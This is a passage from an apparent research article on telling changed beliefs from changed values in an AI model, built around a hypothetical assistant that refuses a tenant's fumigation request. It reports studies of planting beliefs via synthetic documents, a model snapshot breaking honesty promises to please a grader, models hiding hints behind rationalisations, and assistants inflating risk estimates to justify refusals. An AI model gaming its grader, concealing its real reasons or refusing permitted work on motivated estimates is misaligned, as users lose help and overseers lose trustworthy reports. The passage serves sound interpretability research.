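- In 30, the assistant still helps.

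The interaction of 10 points is the 14 requests that need both changes minus the 4 for which either change alone is enough. The borderline fumigation request needs both, but if its benefit to the user were 0.9 instead of 1, either alone would be enough. In a set with many requests for which either change is enough, the interaction would be negative, and each change would seem more important when the developer considered it first.

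The average isn't always the most useful figure. A developer who corrects only the belief about ducts should expect the rate to fall 28 points, from 70% to 42%. Restoring only the old weights should lower it 22 points, to 48%. These drops add up to more than the original rise because undoing either change also removes the interaction. Publishing all four rates lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

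Some published methods use a fixed order. Sun and colleagues, for example, compare a model with an ideal decision-maker and divide the model's losses into a part due to wrong beliefs and a part due to wrong actions. They always swap the belief first, so any interaction counts toward the part due to actions.

The shares also depend on which requests the developer chooses. If the developer added a hundred requests about ladders and bonfires, where the new belief about gas makes no difference, the share due to beliefs would probably fall, even though the assistant would be the same.

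### Uncertainty and "undetermined"

The developer can estimate the uncertainty in each share with a bootstrap. They draw requests at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the sample is the same size as that set. For each request drawn, they keep all the answers and probability reports from both versions. They then refit the weights and recalculate the four rates and the shares. After repeating this a thousand times, they take the middle 95% of the values for each share as its interval.

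The two shares tend to have opposite errors, because a reported belief that is too high makes the fitted weight too low. Suppose each probability in the borderline request has a standard error of 10% of its value. Even if the choices determined the product of probability and weight exactly, the 95% interval for the belief's share would run from about 24% to 80%. The developer could conclude that both causes contributed, but not which contributed more. If repeated answers had a standard deviation of 0.02, getting the standard errors down to 10% would take about 45 answers from the earlier version and 16 from the later one.

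A bootstrap can't detect a consistent error in the reports. If the later version acts on a probability of 0.05 but has learned to report 0.04, the share of the change attributed to belief falls from 52% to 29%, and every resample contains the same error. A different kind of measurement, such as the paired requests that differ only in who sleeps next door, can expose it. If those requests show that k rose from 1 to 1.6, but the fit based on the false report puts k at 2.0, one of the two methods is wrong, and the developer should check the reports first.

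Sometimes the right conclusion is "undetermined". This is different from an even split, which is a claim about the causes. The developer may be sure that the protection rate rose by about 40 points and still have an interval for beliefs that runs from −3 to 42. More answers would narrow an interval like that, but they won't help in other situations:

- One version's reported beliefs don't predict its own choices.
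- Two reasonable ways of asking about beliefs disagree about which cause is larger.
- One version protects at every risk tested, so the data give only a lower limit on its weight.
- The unexplained part of the change is as large as the shares.

These problems call for different questions or different requests. The developer should decide in advance what would count as an undetermined result, because they may be tempted to stop at a wording that gives a clear answer. An undetermined result may still be partly usable. For example, if every method attributes at least 10 points to beliefs, the facts about the ducts are worth checking whatever happened to the weights.

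### A before-and-after study that leaves the causes mixed

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked each model a question, gave it a task, and then asked the question again. The "earlier" and "later" versions were therefore the same network with different amounts of text in its context.

In two of the tasks, another model tried to change the tested model's views, either in a debate or by one-sided persuasion over ten rounds. These experiments used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, chosen because one model would answer them and another would refuse. In the other two tasks, the tested model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched the same subjects online. Before and after these tasks, it answered questions on 51 political issues, such as gun control.

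Geng and colleagues measured a model's "stated belief", usually by having it choose between a supporting and an opposing statement. They also measured its "behavior", such as which software tool it picked for a task when each tool implied a position. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each measure changed. The persuasion figures are for arguments based on information.

| Model | Debate: stated / behavior | Persuasion: stated / behavior | Reading: stated / behavior | Research: stated / behavior |
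|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

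Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between answers. That can't explain much of GPT-5's change in stated position after reading, because its stated positions on the same political questions changed in only 1.7% of cases after research.

The study shows that context can change what models say and do, but it doesn't show whether their beliefs or their value weights changed. Geng and colleagues define a belief shift as a change in either stated belief or behavior, so any new choice counts as one. Their "stated belief" also isn't a probability. If a model comes to support a ban on single-use plastics, that would count as a belief shift whether the model now expects the ban to prevent more pollution or gives pollution more weight against cost and convenience.

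In debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its behavior more often than its stated position, and GPT-5 did the reverse. This gap between the two measures doesn't show whether beliefs or value weights changed, because each measure reflects both. Geng and colleagues suggest that behavior also depends on task demands and safety constraints.

Comparing types of persuasion looks more promising, since some arguments offered facts and others appealed to values. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases after factual arguments and 60.8% after appeals to values. Its behavior changed at nearly the same rate after both (43.3% and 40.0%). But an appeal to values often argues that a position fits values the listener already has, which could persuade a model without changing the weight it gives each value.

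Geng and colleagues also tested whether specific information in the texts caused the shifts after reading. They masked the sentences most closely related to each political question and had the models read the texts again. After conservative texts, Grok 4 changed position in 90% of cases with nothing masked, and in 83% to 90% with 10 to 200 sentences masked. They conclude that the broader framing of a text matters more than particular facts. The result doesn't rule out changed beliefs, because a long book can change what a model expects of governments or markets in general. The test was also small, with three texts and ten questions, so each answer accounts for 3.3 percentage points.

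A developer could adapt the design by asking for probabilities of concrete outcomes before and after the change, and by varying the stakes in the choices. If the change came from context, the developer can also test it directly by rerunning the conversation with the facts about ducts but without the pleas on behalf of the neighbors, then with the pleas but without the facts. Changes that come from training are much harder to divide this way.

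### Testing the procedure on copies with a known change

Before trusting the division, the developer can test it on changes whose causes they know. They make copies of the earlier version and train one to hold a new belief about gas and another to give third parties more weight. A colleague who doesn't know which copy is which then runs the four-way comparison. The colleague should be able to attribute nearly all of the first copy's change to belief and nearly all of the second's to weight. A third copy, trained on unrelated material, should show little change of either kind.

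The results are unlikely to be perfect, but the errors are informative. Suppose the comparison attributes 85% of the planted belief change to belief and 15% to weight, and 10% of the planted weight change to belief and 90% to weight. The 52% belief share in the borderline request is then slightly too low. If x is the true share,

0.85x + 0.10(1 − x) = 0.52

which gives x = 0.56. The correction assumes that the procedure makes the same errors on a natural change as on a planted one.

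Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this half of the check on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented decisions for 100 characters, each choosing between options of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100 and used these to work out which options the character would pick. They then fine-tuned both models on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights.

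They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and estimated the weights from those choices with a logistic regression, which is closely related to the logit fit used for the assistant. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.

This is good evidence that training can plant specific weights and that choices can reveal them, but individual estimates could still be far from the planted weights. With a correlation of 0.84, predicting a planted weight from its estimate would leave a typical error of about 31 points on the scale from −100 to 100. Some of that error comes from the models' imperfect learning, so the estimates may be closer to the weights the models actually used. The developer's task is also harder because a wrong belief can distort the estimated weights. That couldn't happen here, since the questions stated facts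 such as a condo's size and the models didn't have to judge how likely anything was.

Plunkett and colleagues also asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, in conversations that contained no choices. For GPT-4o, the reported weights correlated at 0.54 with the weights estimated from its choices, and for GPT-4o mini the correlation was 0.50. Without fine-tuning, the models gave answers that had almost no correlation with those same weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result.

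Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports of weights that Plunkett and colleagues had not planted. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. It is unknown whether the models produce these reports through introspection, since the fine-tuning may simply have taught them to describe the weights as well as use them.

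The weight that the tenant's assistant reports is useful for checking the fit but is a poor replacement for it. The models were also playing characters. An assistant may describe how Macbeth chooses a condo more accurately than how much it cares about the neighbors, because its training gives it reasons to make itself look good.

Researchers can plant other preferences too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* fine-tuned an open model to preset levels of risk tolerance, and the model's choices closely matched the targets. Testing a copy with planted risk aversion would show whether that aversion is wrongly counted as concern about third parties in the four-way comparison.

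The main method for planting a belief is synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that assume a claim is true, and researchers train the target model on them as though they were ordinary text. Documents meant to plant the belief about gas might describe buildings where neighboring flats share ventilation ducts.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models hold such beliefs. They planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared the documents with a persuasive prompt and with direct edits to the network. They checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represented the claim as true. In one related task, a model trained to think that cakes bake at 450°F instead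 of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven.

The documents did well on all three tests unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge, as a false law of gravity does. Models with a persuasive prompt used the claim in related tasks but often abandoned it under pressure, and the direct edits did poorly throughout. Shared ducts are plausible, so the documents should work for the tenant's assistant. But Slocum and colleagues measured whether a model sided with a claim, whereas the developer needs to move a probability from 0.03 to 0.08. The documents would therefore have to convey how often gas reaches a neighbor, and the developer would have to check the new probability in the copy.

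Training on documents can have side effects. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. They also trained one model to believe whatever fact appeared in a special tag in its prompt. On simple questions about facts absent from its training, the share of answers that acted on the tagged fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% in the original Qwen3-8B to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. This model largely kept its ability to tell real things from invented ones.

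The tag would suit the developer's check well because the same network could answer the tenant twice, with opposite facts about ducts in the tag, so no difference in training could explain a change in its choices. But the planted beliefs were weaker than those from separate training when a user pushed back, and the model still cited the prompt fairly often in practical tasks. Training it to stop made its answers look more like belief, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this also made that measure of belief harder to trust.

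The kind of training text matters because some texts instil more than a belief. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions reflected one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or being lovable. On a questionnaire about topics not covered in training, such as how to cope with a problem or explain an event, the models chose the answer that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before.

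The training also changed behavior on unrelated tasks. On questions that both groups could answer correctly, models trained on reactions from someone who feels incapable said "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. When "I don't know" was not an option, the two groups got about equally many questions right, so the first group had not lost the knowledge.

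Wu and colleagues use "belief" for a pattern of responses, which can include a value weight. Suppose a model treats a wrong answer as four times as bad as saying "I don't know". It should abstain whenever its confidence is below 75%. A model that is 80% confident will answer, but it will start to abstain if its confidence falls to 70%, or if it comes to treat a wrong answer as six times as bad. Stated doubts about its own ability could produce either change. For the same reason, training the assistant on first-person worries about the people next door would be a bad way to give it a belief about gas, since it would probably also change the weight it puts on neighbors.

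### Has anyone planted both?

No published study appears to have given one copy of a model new beliefs and another copy new value weights, then tested whether a single procedure could tell the two apart. Several studies have done part of this.

The closest experiment is by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. To plant a value, they trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority: users, OpenAI's leadership, or the grader, an automated program that scores a model's answers during training. They then used synthetic documents to plant beliefs about which coding style each authority preferred, and observed which style the copies used.

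Højmark and colleagues first tried planting a belief about one authority at a time, but this failed. When a copy trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given the belief that European law required a certain style, it inferred that the leadership wanted that style too and adopted it. So the researchers planted beliefs that the authorities had opposite preferences, then trained a second model with the preferences swapped. On short programming tasks, the difference between the two models correctly showed which authority each copy had learned to please.

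The same problem could affect the tenant's assistant. A copy that learns about shared ducts may also infer that the law requires a warning, or that the tenant is in danger. Comparing it with a copy trained on equally long documents about separate ducts would cancel any effects that the two sets of documents share. Neither set should show anyone warning the neighbors, because a copy might imitate that behavior. Højmark and colleagues kept descriptions of AI behavior out of their documents for this reason.

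They also applied the method to an early and a late snapshot of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. The snapshots had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often each snapshot broke the promise.

| | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
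| Early snapshot | 24% | 40% |
| Late snapshot | 9% | 87% |

This has the same layout as the four-way comparison, with real models in every cell. The planted belief made a difference of 16 points in the early snapshot and 78 points in the late one, which suggests training had raised the weight on pleasing the grader. The late snapshot may also have absorbed the documents more fully, in which case part of the increase would come from a difference in belief. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues would have needed to measure how strongly each snapshot held the planted belief and include that in the comparison.

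Two other studies compared two ways of training models, but neither planted both a belief and a weight. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compared training on political conversations with training on factual documents. The conversations changed what models did in later tasks, while the documents changed their answers to direct questions but not their actions. The two kinds of training covered different topics, which may partly explain the contrast. Still, the result suggests that a copy may report a planted belief without acting on it, although the models in Slocum and colleagues' experiments did act on theirs.

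Sun and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B either to report accurate probabilities or to make better decisions. The prompts stated the penalty for each error, so the training was not meant to change the models' values. Training on probabilities made the reports more accurate, but it improved decisions much less when the researchers asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. Training on decisions improved decisions but left the reported probabilities almost as inaccurate as before.

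Both results would distort the four-way comparison. If a copy now reports a gas risk of 0.08 instead of 0.03 but makes the same choices, the fit will show a drop of almost two-thirds in its weight on the neighbors. If a copy has learned to choose differently without changing its reports, the fit will attribute the whole change to its weights or its noise. The developer therefore has to check first that changing a planted copy's belief changes its choices accordingly.

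The full experiment on the tenant's assistant would need four copies: one with the new belief about gas, one with the higher weight on third parties, one with both and one with neither. To raise the weight, the developer could train a copy on choices about ladders and bonfires in which a chance device sets the odds, so that the copy has no reason to revise its beliefs about real dangers. If the comparison predicted protection rates of 48% for the new belief alone and 42% for the new weight alone, the developer could test this by giving those two copies the same requests and measuring their actual rates.

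## Changes that are neither clearly belief nor clearly value

Apart from noise, the four-way comparison attributes every part of a change that it explains to either beliefs or value weights. Some changes don't fit either label well, however good the measurements are. If the later version demands a warning because it now thinks that neighbors have a right to one, it may have learned something or come to care about something new. The developer needs to define what counts as a change in belief alone before choosing a label.

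### What stays fixed when only beliefs change

Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory gives every prospect a desirability, which is roughly how welcome the news of it would be. If a prospect could come true in several ways, its desirability is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities. New beliefs can therefore make an option more or less desirable to an agent whose values haven't changed. Jeffrey discussed such changes briefly in *A note on the kinematics of preference* (1977), and Bradley built a general account of them in *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007).

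Let v be desirability before a change and w desirability after it. The desirability of a prospect X given a circumstance C is

v(X | C) = v(X and C) − v(C) + v(T)

where T is something certain to be true, such as "it will rain or it won't". Subtracting v(C) leaves what X adds once C is known. If the agent has only changed its mind about which circumstance is the actual one, then

w(X | C) = v(X | C), for every prospect X and every circumstance C

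Bradley calls this condition rigidity. To find the new desirability of an option, we then average its old desirabilities in the various circumstances, using the new probabilities. (Bradley also subtracts a constant, but it is the same for every option and doesn't affect choices.)

For the tenant's assistant, the circumstances are again the bad state, in which the gas would make an unwarned neighbor ill, and the good state. The table shows how much more desirable helping is than insisting on a warning.

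| | Earlier version | Belief changed | Weight changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the bad state | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Helping minus warning, bad state | −19 | −19 | −52.3 |
| Helping minus warning, good state | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Helping minus warning, overall | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The new belief does not change the second or third row, while the new weight changes the second. The developer should compare the gap between two options, not the desirability of one, because the zero point is partly a convention. Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that an analyst can hold fixed either the desirabilities of fully specified possibilities or the rule that old news has a value of zero, but usually cannot keep both after learning something. Jeffrey had already pointed out that this is only a choice of scale, and the gap is the same either way.

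A changed belief can look like a changed value if the circumstances aren't described in enough detail. Suppose the earlier version estimates that half of all gas illnesses are a night of nausea, with a severity of 5, and half are lasting lung damage, with a severity of 35. The average severity is 20. The later version has read that 80% of cases involve lung damage, so its average is 29. In the bad state, the gap between helping and warning goes from −19 to −28, which looks like a change of values. But if the developer splits the bad state into "nausea" and "lung damage", the severities are still 5 and 35, and only the probabilities have changed.

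Bradley proves a general version of this point. Conditional desirabilities can stay the same within a circumstance only if the probabilities of everything else within it also stay the same. Any change in belief inside a circumstance will therefore look like a change in value. Schwarz avoids the problem by using possibilities so specific that each can come true in only one way. He calls their desirabilities the agent's "basic values". Nobody could write out such possibilities for a block of flats, but the developer can stop splitting circumstances once both versions give the same probabilities for everything that matters within each one.

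### The same injury, judged worse

Suppose the later version puts the severity of gas poisoning at 40. If it had learned only that lung damage is more common, the figure would be 29. The rest of the increase must come from how it rates the injuries. It now rates lung damage at about 49 instead of 35, which gives 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 49, or about 40. So the changed belief multiplied the severity by 1.45, and the changed rating multiplied it by a further 1.38.

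Calling the second factor a change of value assumes that the description of the injury left nothing out. Someone who has been short of breath for a year may rate lung damage as worse than someone who has read a list of symptoms does, and may say that they know more about it. A model trained on patients' accounts could be in a similar position. Bradley discusses people who learn about heavy drinking by doing it, or discover a snake in the house by stepping on it. These experiences can change attitudes in ways that the facts alone would not, and then rigidity fails. The test therefore classes the effect of the patients' accounts as more than a change of belief, though a critic could reply that the circumstances should have included what the illness feels like.

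The developer can check whether the higher rating reflects new knowledge. If the patient accounts also made the model better at predicting how many patients give up work or stop climbing stairs, part of the increase probably comes from knowledge. If its predictions haven't changed, "value" is the better label. The developer should also ask the model to rate the same lung damage in the tenant. If that rating rises equally, the model has changed its view of the injury rather than the weight it gives third parties.

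### A new moral belief

Now suppose that both versions put the gas risk at 0.03 but differ over whether neighbors have a right to be warned. If neighbors have this right, keeping silent wrongs them even when no gas gets through, which counts as a loss of 4 units. The earlier version gives this moral claim a probability of 0.05 and the later one 0.25. Without the claim, helping is better than warning by 0.4 units. When the loss is included and weighted by its probability, the earlier version still prefers to help, by 0.4 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, but the later one prefers to warn, by 0.25 × 4 − 0.4 = 0.6.

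If the circumstances include only physical facts, this is a change of value, because the advantage of helping in the good state falls from 0.8 to 0 although nothing about gas or ducts has changed. If the circumstances also include moral facts, it is a change of belief, because the two versions differ only in the probabilities they assign to those circumstances. For both versions, the advantage of helping is −3 in "good state, and the neighbors have a right" and 1 in "good state, and they have no such right".

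*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) describes possible worlds in this second way, as pairs of a complete set of physical facts and a complete set of normative ones. Many philosophers hold that the physical facts determine the moral ones, which would make most such pairs impossible. Bradley and List reply that an agent who doesn't know the correct moral theory can still reasonably treat many of them as open possibilities.

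The deeper objection is that a moral opinion that moves an agent to act can't be just a belief. On the Humean view, named after David Hume, agents use beliefs only to work out how to get what they desire. *Desire as belief* (Lewis, 1988) defended this view against the thesis that a rational agent desires something exactly as much as it believes it to be good. Lewis added the premise that learning that something is true doesn't change how desirable it is. Together, the thesis and the premise imply that learning this never changes the probability that it is good.

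No agent that updates by Bayes' rule can guarantee this. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two claims, "the neighbors will get a warning" and "a warning would be good", and treats them as independent. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 1/4. If the assistant learns that at least one claim is true, that rules out one combination and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The probability that a warning would be good is now 2/3, but it is only 1/2 given that the neighbors get one. The two claims are no longer independent, so the thesis and the second premise can't both hold.

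In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) reject the second premise. Desirability in Jeffrey's theory measures the value of news, and an agent that already knows something gets no news from hearing it again. Bradley and List add that the premise holds where moral and factual beliefs are independent and the agent learns only facts, but Lewis's contradiction arises in a different case, when the agent learns something that links the two and its evaluation ought to change.

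The thesis still needs revision. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine two friends who have fallen overboard. We are nearly certain that saving either one would be good, and saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, but a probability close to 1 cannot be doubled. *Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome, 1991) had already proposed that rational desire follows expected goodness instead, which allows for degrees of goodness. The calculation for the tenant uses expected goodness when it multiplies 0.25 by 4. Broome argues that Humeans and their opponents can both accept this version.

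So under decision theory, this change can be called a change of belief, but it doesn't have to be. A developer can test whether the label suits a particular model by asking the earlier and later versions to choose, first supposing that neighbors have no right to a warning and then supposing that they do. Lewis gives an extreme example of such a supposition. He places a high value on a world of everlasting agony in the case where pain is the only good, but gives that case almost no credence. If the two versions make the same choices under each supposition and differ only in how likely they think the right is, the change behaves like one of belief. If only the later version chooses a warning when both suppose that nobody has a right to one, something other than belief in that right has changed.

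The versions' answers about the neighbors' right should also predict their choices. Stefánsson and Bradley treat the link between believing something good and desiring it as a requirement of rationality, which ordinary people often violate. A model could likewise learn to say that the neighbors have the right and still draw up the tenant's plan.

### Safety as a means to something else

A model may protect neighbors more because it thinks this is good for the user. Suppose the later version has learned that a tenant who makes a neighbor ill faces a two-thirds chance of a lawsuit, which would be a loss of 50 units for him. Each illness now means a loss of 20 for the neighbor and an expected loss of 33.3 for the tenant, or 53.3 in total, and 0.03 × 53.3 is 1.6. If the developer's formula has no term for lawsuits, fitting it gives a value weight of 2.67, although the model cares about the neighbor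 exactly as much as before.

On Bradley's account, this is a change of belief. When an outcome becomes more likely given some option, the option becomes more desirable if the agent likes that outcome and less desirable if it doesn't. In Bradley's example, someone learns that red wine, unlike white, lowers the risk of a heart attack, and comes to prefer red without any change in taste. In the tenant's case, the gap between helping and warning is still −19 in the circumstance "the neighbor would fall ill and nobody would sue". The new belief is about courts, not gas, so a developer who measures only the probability of illness will miss it.

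The same can happen with a model that expects its developer to approve of caution. A later version of the tenant's assistant could give the neighbors a higher weight for that reason alone. Højmark and colleagues found that planting beliefs in a model about what a grader preferred changed how often it broke a promise.

There is still a case for calling it a value, because the higher fitted weight correctly predicts the model's next choice about fumigation. But the prediction will fail when protecting a neighbor no longer serves the user. The developer can check this by telling the model that the tenant's insurance covers all claims, or that the developer has no preference about such requests. If the extra caution disappears, the model valued safety as a means to another end.

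If the caution remains, the result is harder to interpret. The model may not have believed the added sentence, or the caution may have started as a way to avoid lawsuits and become a habit during training. A model that still protects neighbors after it stops expecting lawsuits has changed its values by Bradley's test, even if a belief about lawsuits led to the change.

### A probability that follows the decision

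In another kind of case, the tendency to refuse changes the belief, rather than the other way around. The later version already leans toward refusing, because of its value weights or a general habit, and this raises its estimate of the risk from 0.03 to 0.08. This is motivated reasoning, which Järviniemi and colleagues also suspected in Mythos 5.

The rise from 0.03 to 0.08 counts as a change of belief under both the rigidity test and the four-way comparison. But the belief has no independent source for the developer to correct. If the developer shows the model a ventilation plan with separate ducts, the model may accept the plan and cite cracks in the wall as a risk instead. That is a good reason to call the rise a change of value, or at least to report that the leaning caused the change in belief.

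It can be rational for a decision to influence a belief. Bradley notes that deciding to do something is a reason to believe that one will do it. Learning that someone else plans to take the bus may also be a reason to think the bus is reliable, since they may know more about it. Similarly, a model could treat its own reluctance as a sign that it has noticed a danger it can't yet name. This would be reasonable if its reluctance had predicted leaks well in the past, but not if training had made it reluctant about everything.

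Experiments have found that models can write reasoning to justify an answer they reached for other reasons. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave several families of models multiple-choice questions with a hint favoring one option. The models often switched to the hinted option and justified it without mentioning the hint. Classifiers trained on the models' activations predicted this rationalization before the models had written any reasoning, as well as another language model did after reading all of it. Classifiers applied after the reasoning did better than that language model.

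For the tenant's assistant, the equivalent would be a refusal that a probe can predict before the model has written anything about gas. Early prediction alone wouldn't prove that the estimate is motivated, because the model could have judged the risk while reading the request. The hint experiment avoids this ambiguity because the researchers know what changed the answer.

Training can strengthen motivated reasoning. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), as training progressed, models increasingly justified behavior that went against their written principles. But *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning on ten models from five families and found that, without an assigned persona, the models did not show the human pattern of bias. Those studies concern political opinions, so they leave open whether a model biases its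 estimate of a risk to justify a refusal.

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) seems to come closer, since it deals with probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama gave 16 models descriptions of 60 situations, such as someone taking an exam, and asked separately for the probability of the good outcome and of the bad one. Their score is the sum of the two answers minus 100. Fourteen models scored between +4.2 and +16.6, which they call optimism. Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7, which they call pessimism.

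The score doesn't justify those names. A model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure scores −15, and so does a model that reverses those probabilities. A positive score means that the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, whichever outcome the model favors.

Two of Cho and Koshiyama's other results still bear on the tenant's case. When the scenario stated the rate, all the models repeated it and the score was zero, so the distortion arose only when a model had to form its own estimate. They also compared base models with the chat assistants built from them. The extra training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. So training a model to be an assistant can change the probabilities it reports even when the scenarios contain no new evidence.

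Wu and colleagues found that training a model only on short reactions to everyday events can also change how it interprets a situation. Emotionally neutral replies to the same events did not have this effect. The effect was stronger when the reactions were the model's own replies than when the same sentences were presented as examples on a therapy worksheet. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average shifts toward the trained belief were 22.0 and 11.2 percentage points, respectively. Training the assistant to refuse might similarly raise its estimates of danger, but Wu and colleagues measured which replies a model gave the highest probability, not its probabilities of harm.

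To test the later version, the developer can ask about the same leak in a prompt that gives the model no reason to refuse. For example, a building engineer might ask how often gas from one flat makes people next door ill, with the same walls, ducts and dose. If the model also gives the engineer 8%, its estimate doesn't depend on having a request to refuse. If it gives the engineer 3% and the tenant 8%, the tenant's request has probably raised the estimate. The developer should ask the earlier version the engineer's question too, in case it also answers engineers and tenants differently.

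### A rule instead of a weight

In the cases so far, the assistant has weighed harm against benefit, even if a false belief or a hidden purpose affected the result. It might instead follow a rule, such as "never help with fumigation unless the neighbors know", or apply a cutoff, such as "insist on a warning if the risk is 5% or more". A logit model fitted to its choices will still produce a value weight, but that weight won't describe how the assistant makes them.

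The difference shows when the stakes change. The table gives the risk at which each kind of assistant starts to protect the neighbors.

| Request | Weighs expected harm (k = 1) | Fixed cutoff | Rule: always warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request (B = 1, H = 20) | 5% | 5% | Any risk |
| Illness twice as severe (H = 40) | 2.5% | 5% | Any risk |
| Benefit twice as large (B = 2) | 10% | 5% | Any risk |

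A developer who fits a weight to each row separately will get 1, 0.5 and 2 for the assistant with the cutoff. If the fitted weight has to change whenever the stakes do, that suggests the assistant has no such weight. If the assistant that always warns still does so at a risk of one in a million, its weight would have to be at least 50,000, and higher still if it also warned at smaller risks.

Another check is to vary the probability and size of a harm while keeping the expected harm constant. A 5% chance of a harm of 20 and a 50% chance of a harm of 2 both have an expected harm of 1. An assistant that weighs expected harm would treat them alike. One with a fixed 10% cutoff on probability would protect only in the second case, and one that is averse to small chances of serious harm would be more careful in the first.

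Many tests of rational choice can't detect a fixed cutoff. The finding that capable models' decisions follow a single inferred belief doesn't rule one out, because a fixed cutoff on that belief would produce the same pattern. The tests of reported beliefs by Yamin and colleagues allow any utilities, so an assistant with a cutoff can pass them too. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models contracts and found that they accepted or declined them roughly as a rational agent would, given the models' stated chances of success. The analysis looked for a separate threshold at each level of wealth, which is a useful precaution because a threshold is evidence of weighing only if it moves with the stakes.

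Evidence from gambles is mixed on whether models weigh outcomes or follow a fixed rule. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) plotted how often models took a risk against the difference in expected value between the options. When the models reasoned before answering, the fitted curves typically implied that they valued gains almost in proportion to their size, as they would if they were weighing outcomes. But *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models' choices under risk closely matched the options most likely to succeed. Models would choose this way if they followed a rule of picking the option most likely to succeed, though the study attributes the pattern to models misjudging probabilities. Neither result involves harm to a third party, where training is more likely to have taught a model fixed rules.

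*ManagerBench* did involve harm to people. Either a rule or a very high weight on preventing harm would explain why a larger benefit hardly affected GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. To tell which it was, the developer would have to raise the benefit much further or lower the risk until one of the models changed its choice.

If the earlier version weighed harms and the later one follows a rule, it is natural to call the change one of values, since no new fact about ducts will undo it. A changed belief can also alter what a rule-following assistant does, because some rules have factual triggers. For example, an assistant may have followed the rule "demand a warning whenever flats share ducts" all along, and only now have learned that these flats do. Its belief about the flats has changed while its rule has stayed the same, and it never estimated how likely anyone was to fall ill. The developer can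 find the trigger by changing one fact at a time, starting with the ducts, and leaving the stated risk of illness the same.

### Beliefs and desires as whatever best predicts action

These disputes assume that there is a fact about what the assistant believes and values. Interpretationists hold that such facts are nothing more than what makes an agent's actions predictable. Smolin and Wilder quote Goldstein and Lederman's definition, under which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder don't commit to this view, though their method suits it.

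An interpretationist would settle the cases above by asking which description best predicts the assistant's behavior, whether or not the network computes anything that resembles a belief. If the later version behaves like the earlier one when it supposes that neighbors have no right to a warning, a description that includes a moral belief predicts more than one that includes a new weight, so it is the better description. If a cutoff predicts the choices better than any weight, then on this view the assistant has a cutoff.

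The view also allows different answers about whose beliefs have changed. Smolin and Wilder list several candidates, including the underlying network, one running conversation and a persona the model adopts. If a long conversation has convinced the assistant that the flats share ducts, that conversation's belief has changed, but the network's may not have.

The main objection is that different descriptions often predict the same choices equally well. The rescaling argument showed this for utilities that vary with the state, but in Jeffrey's theory the problem arises even when they don't. Bradley uses a theorem by Ethan Bolker to set out which pairs of probabilities and desirabilities represent the same preferences. There are many such pairs unless desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit.

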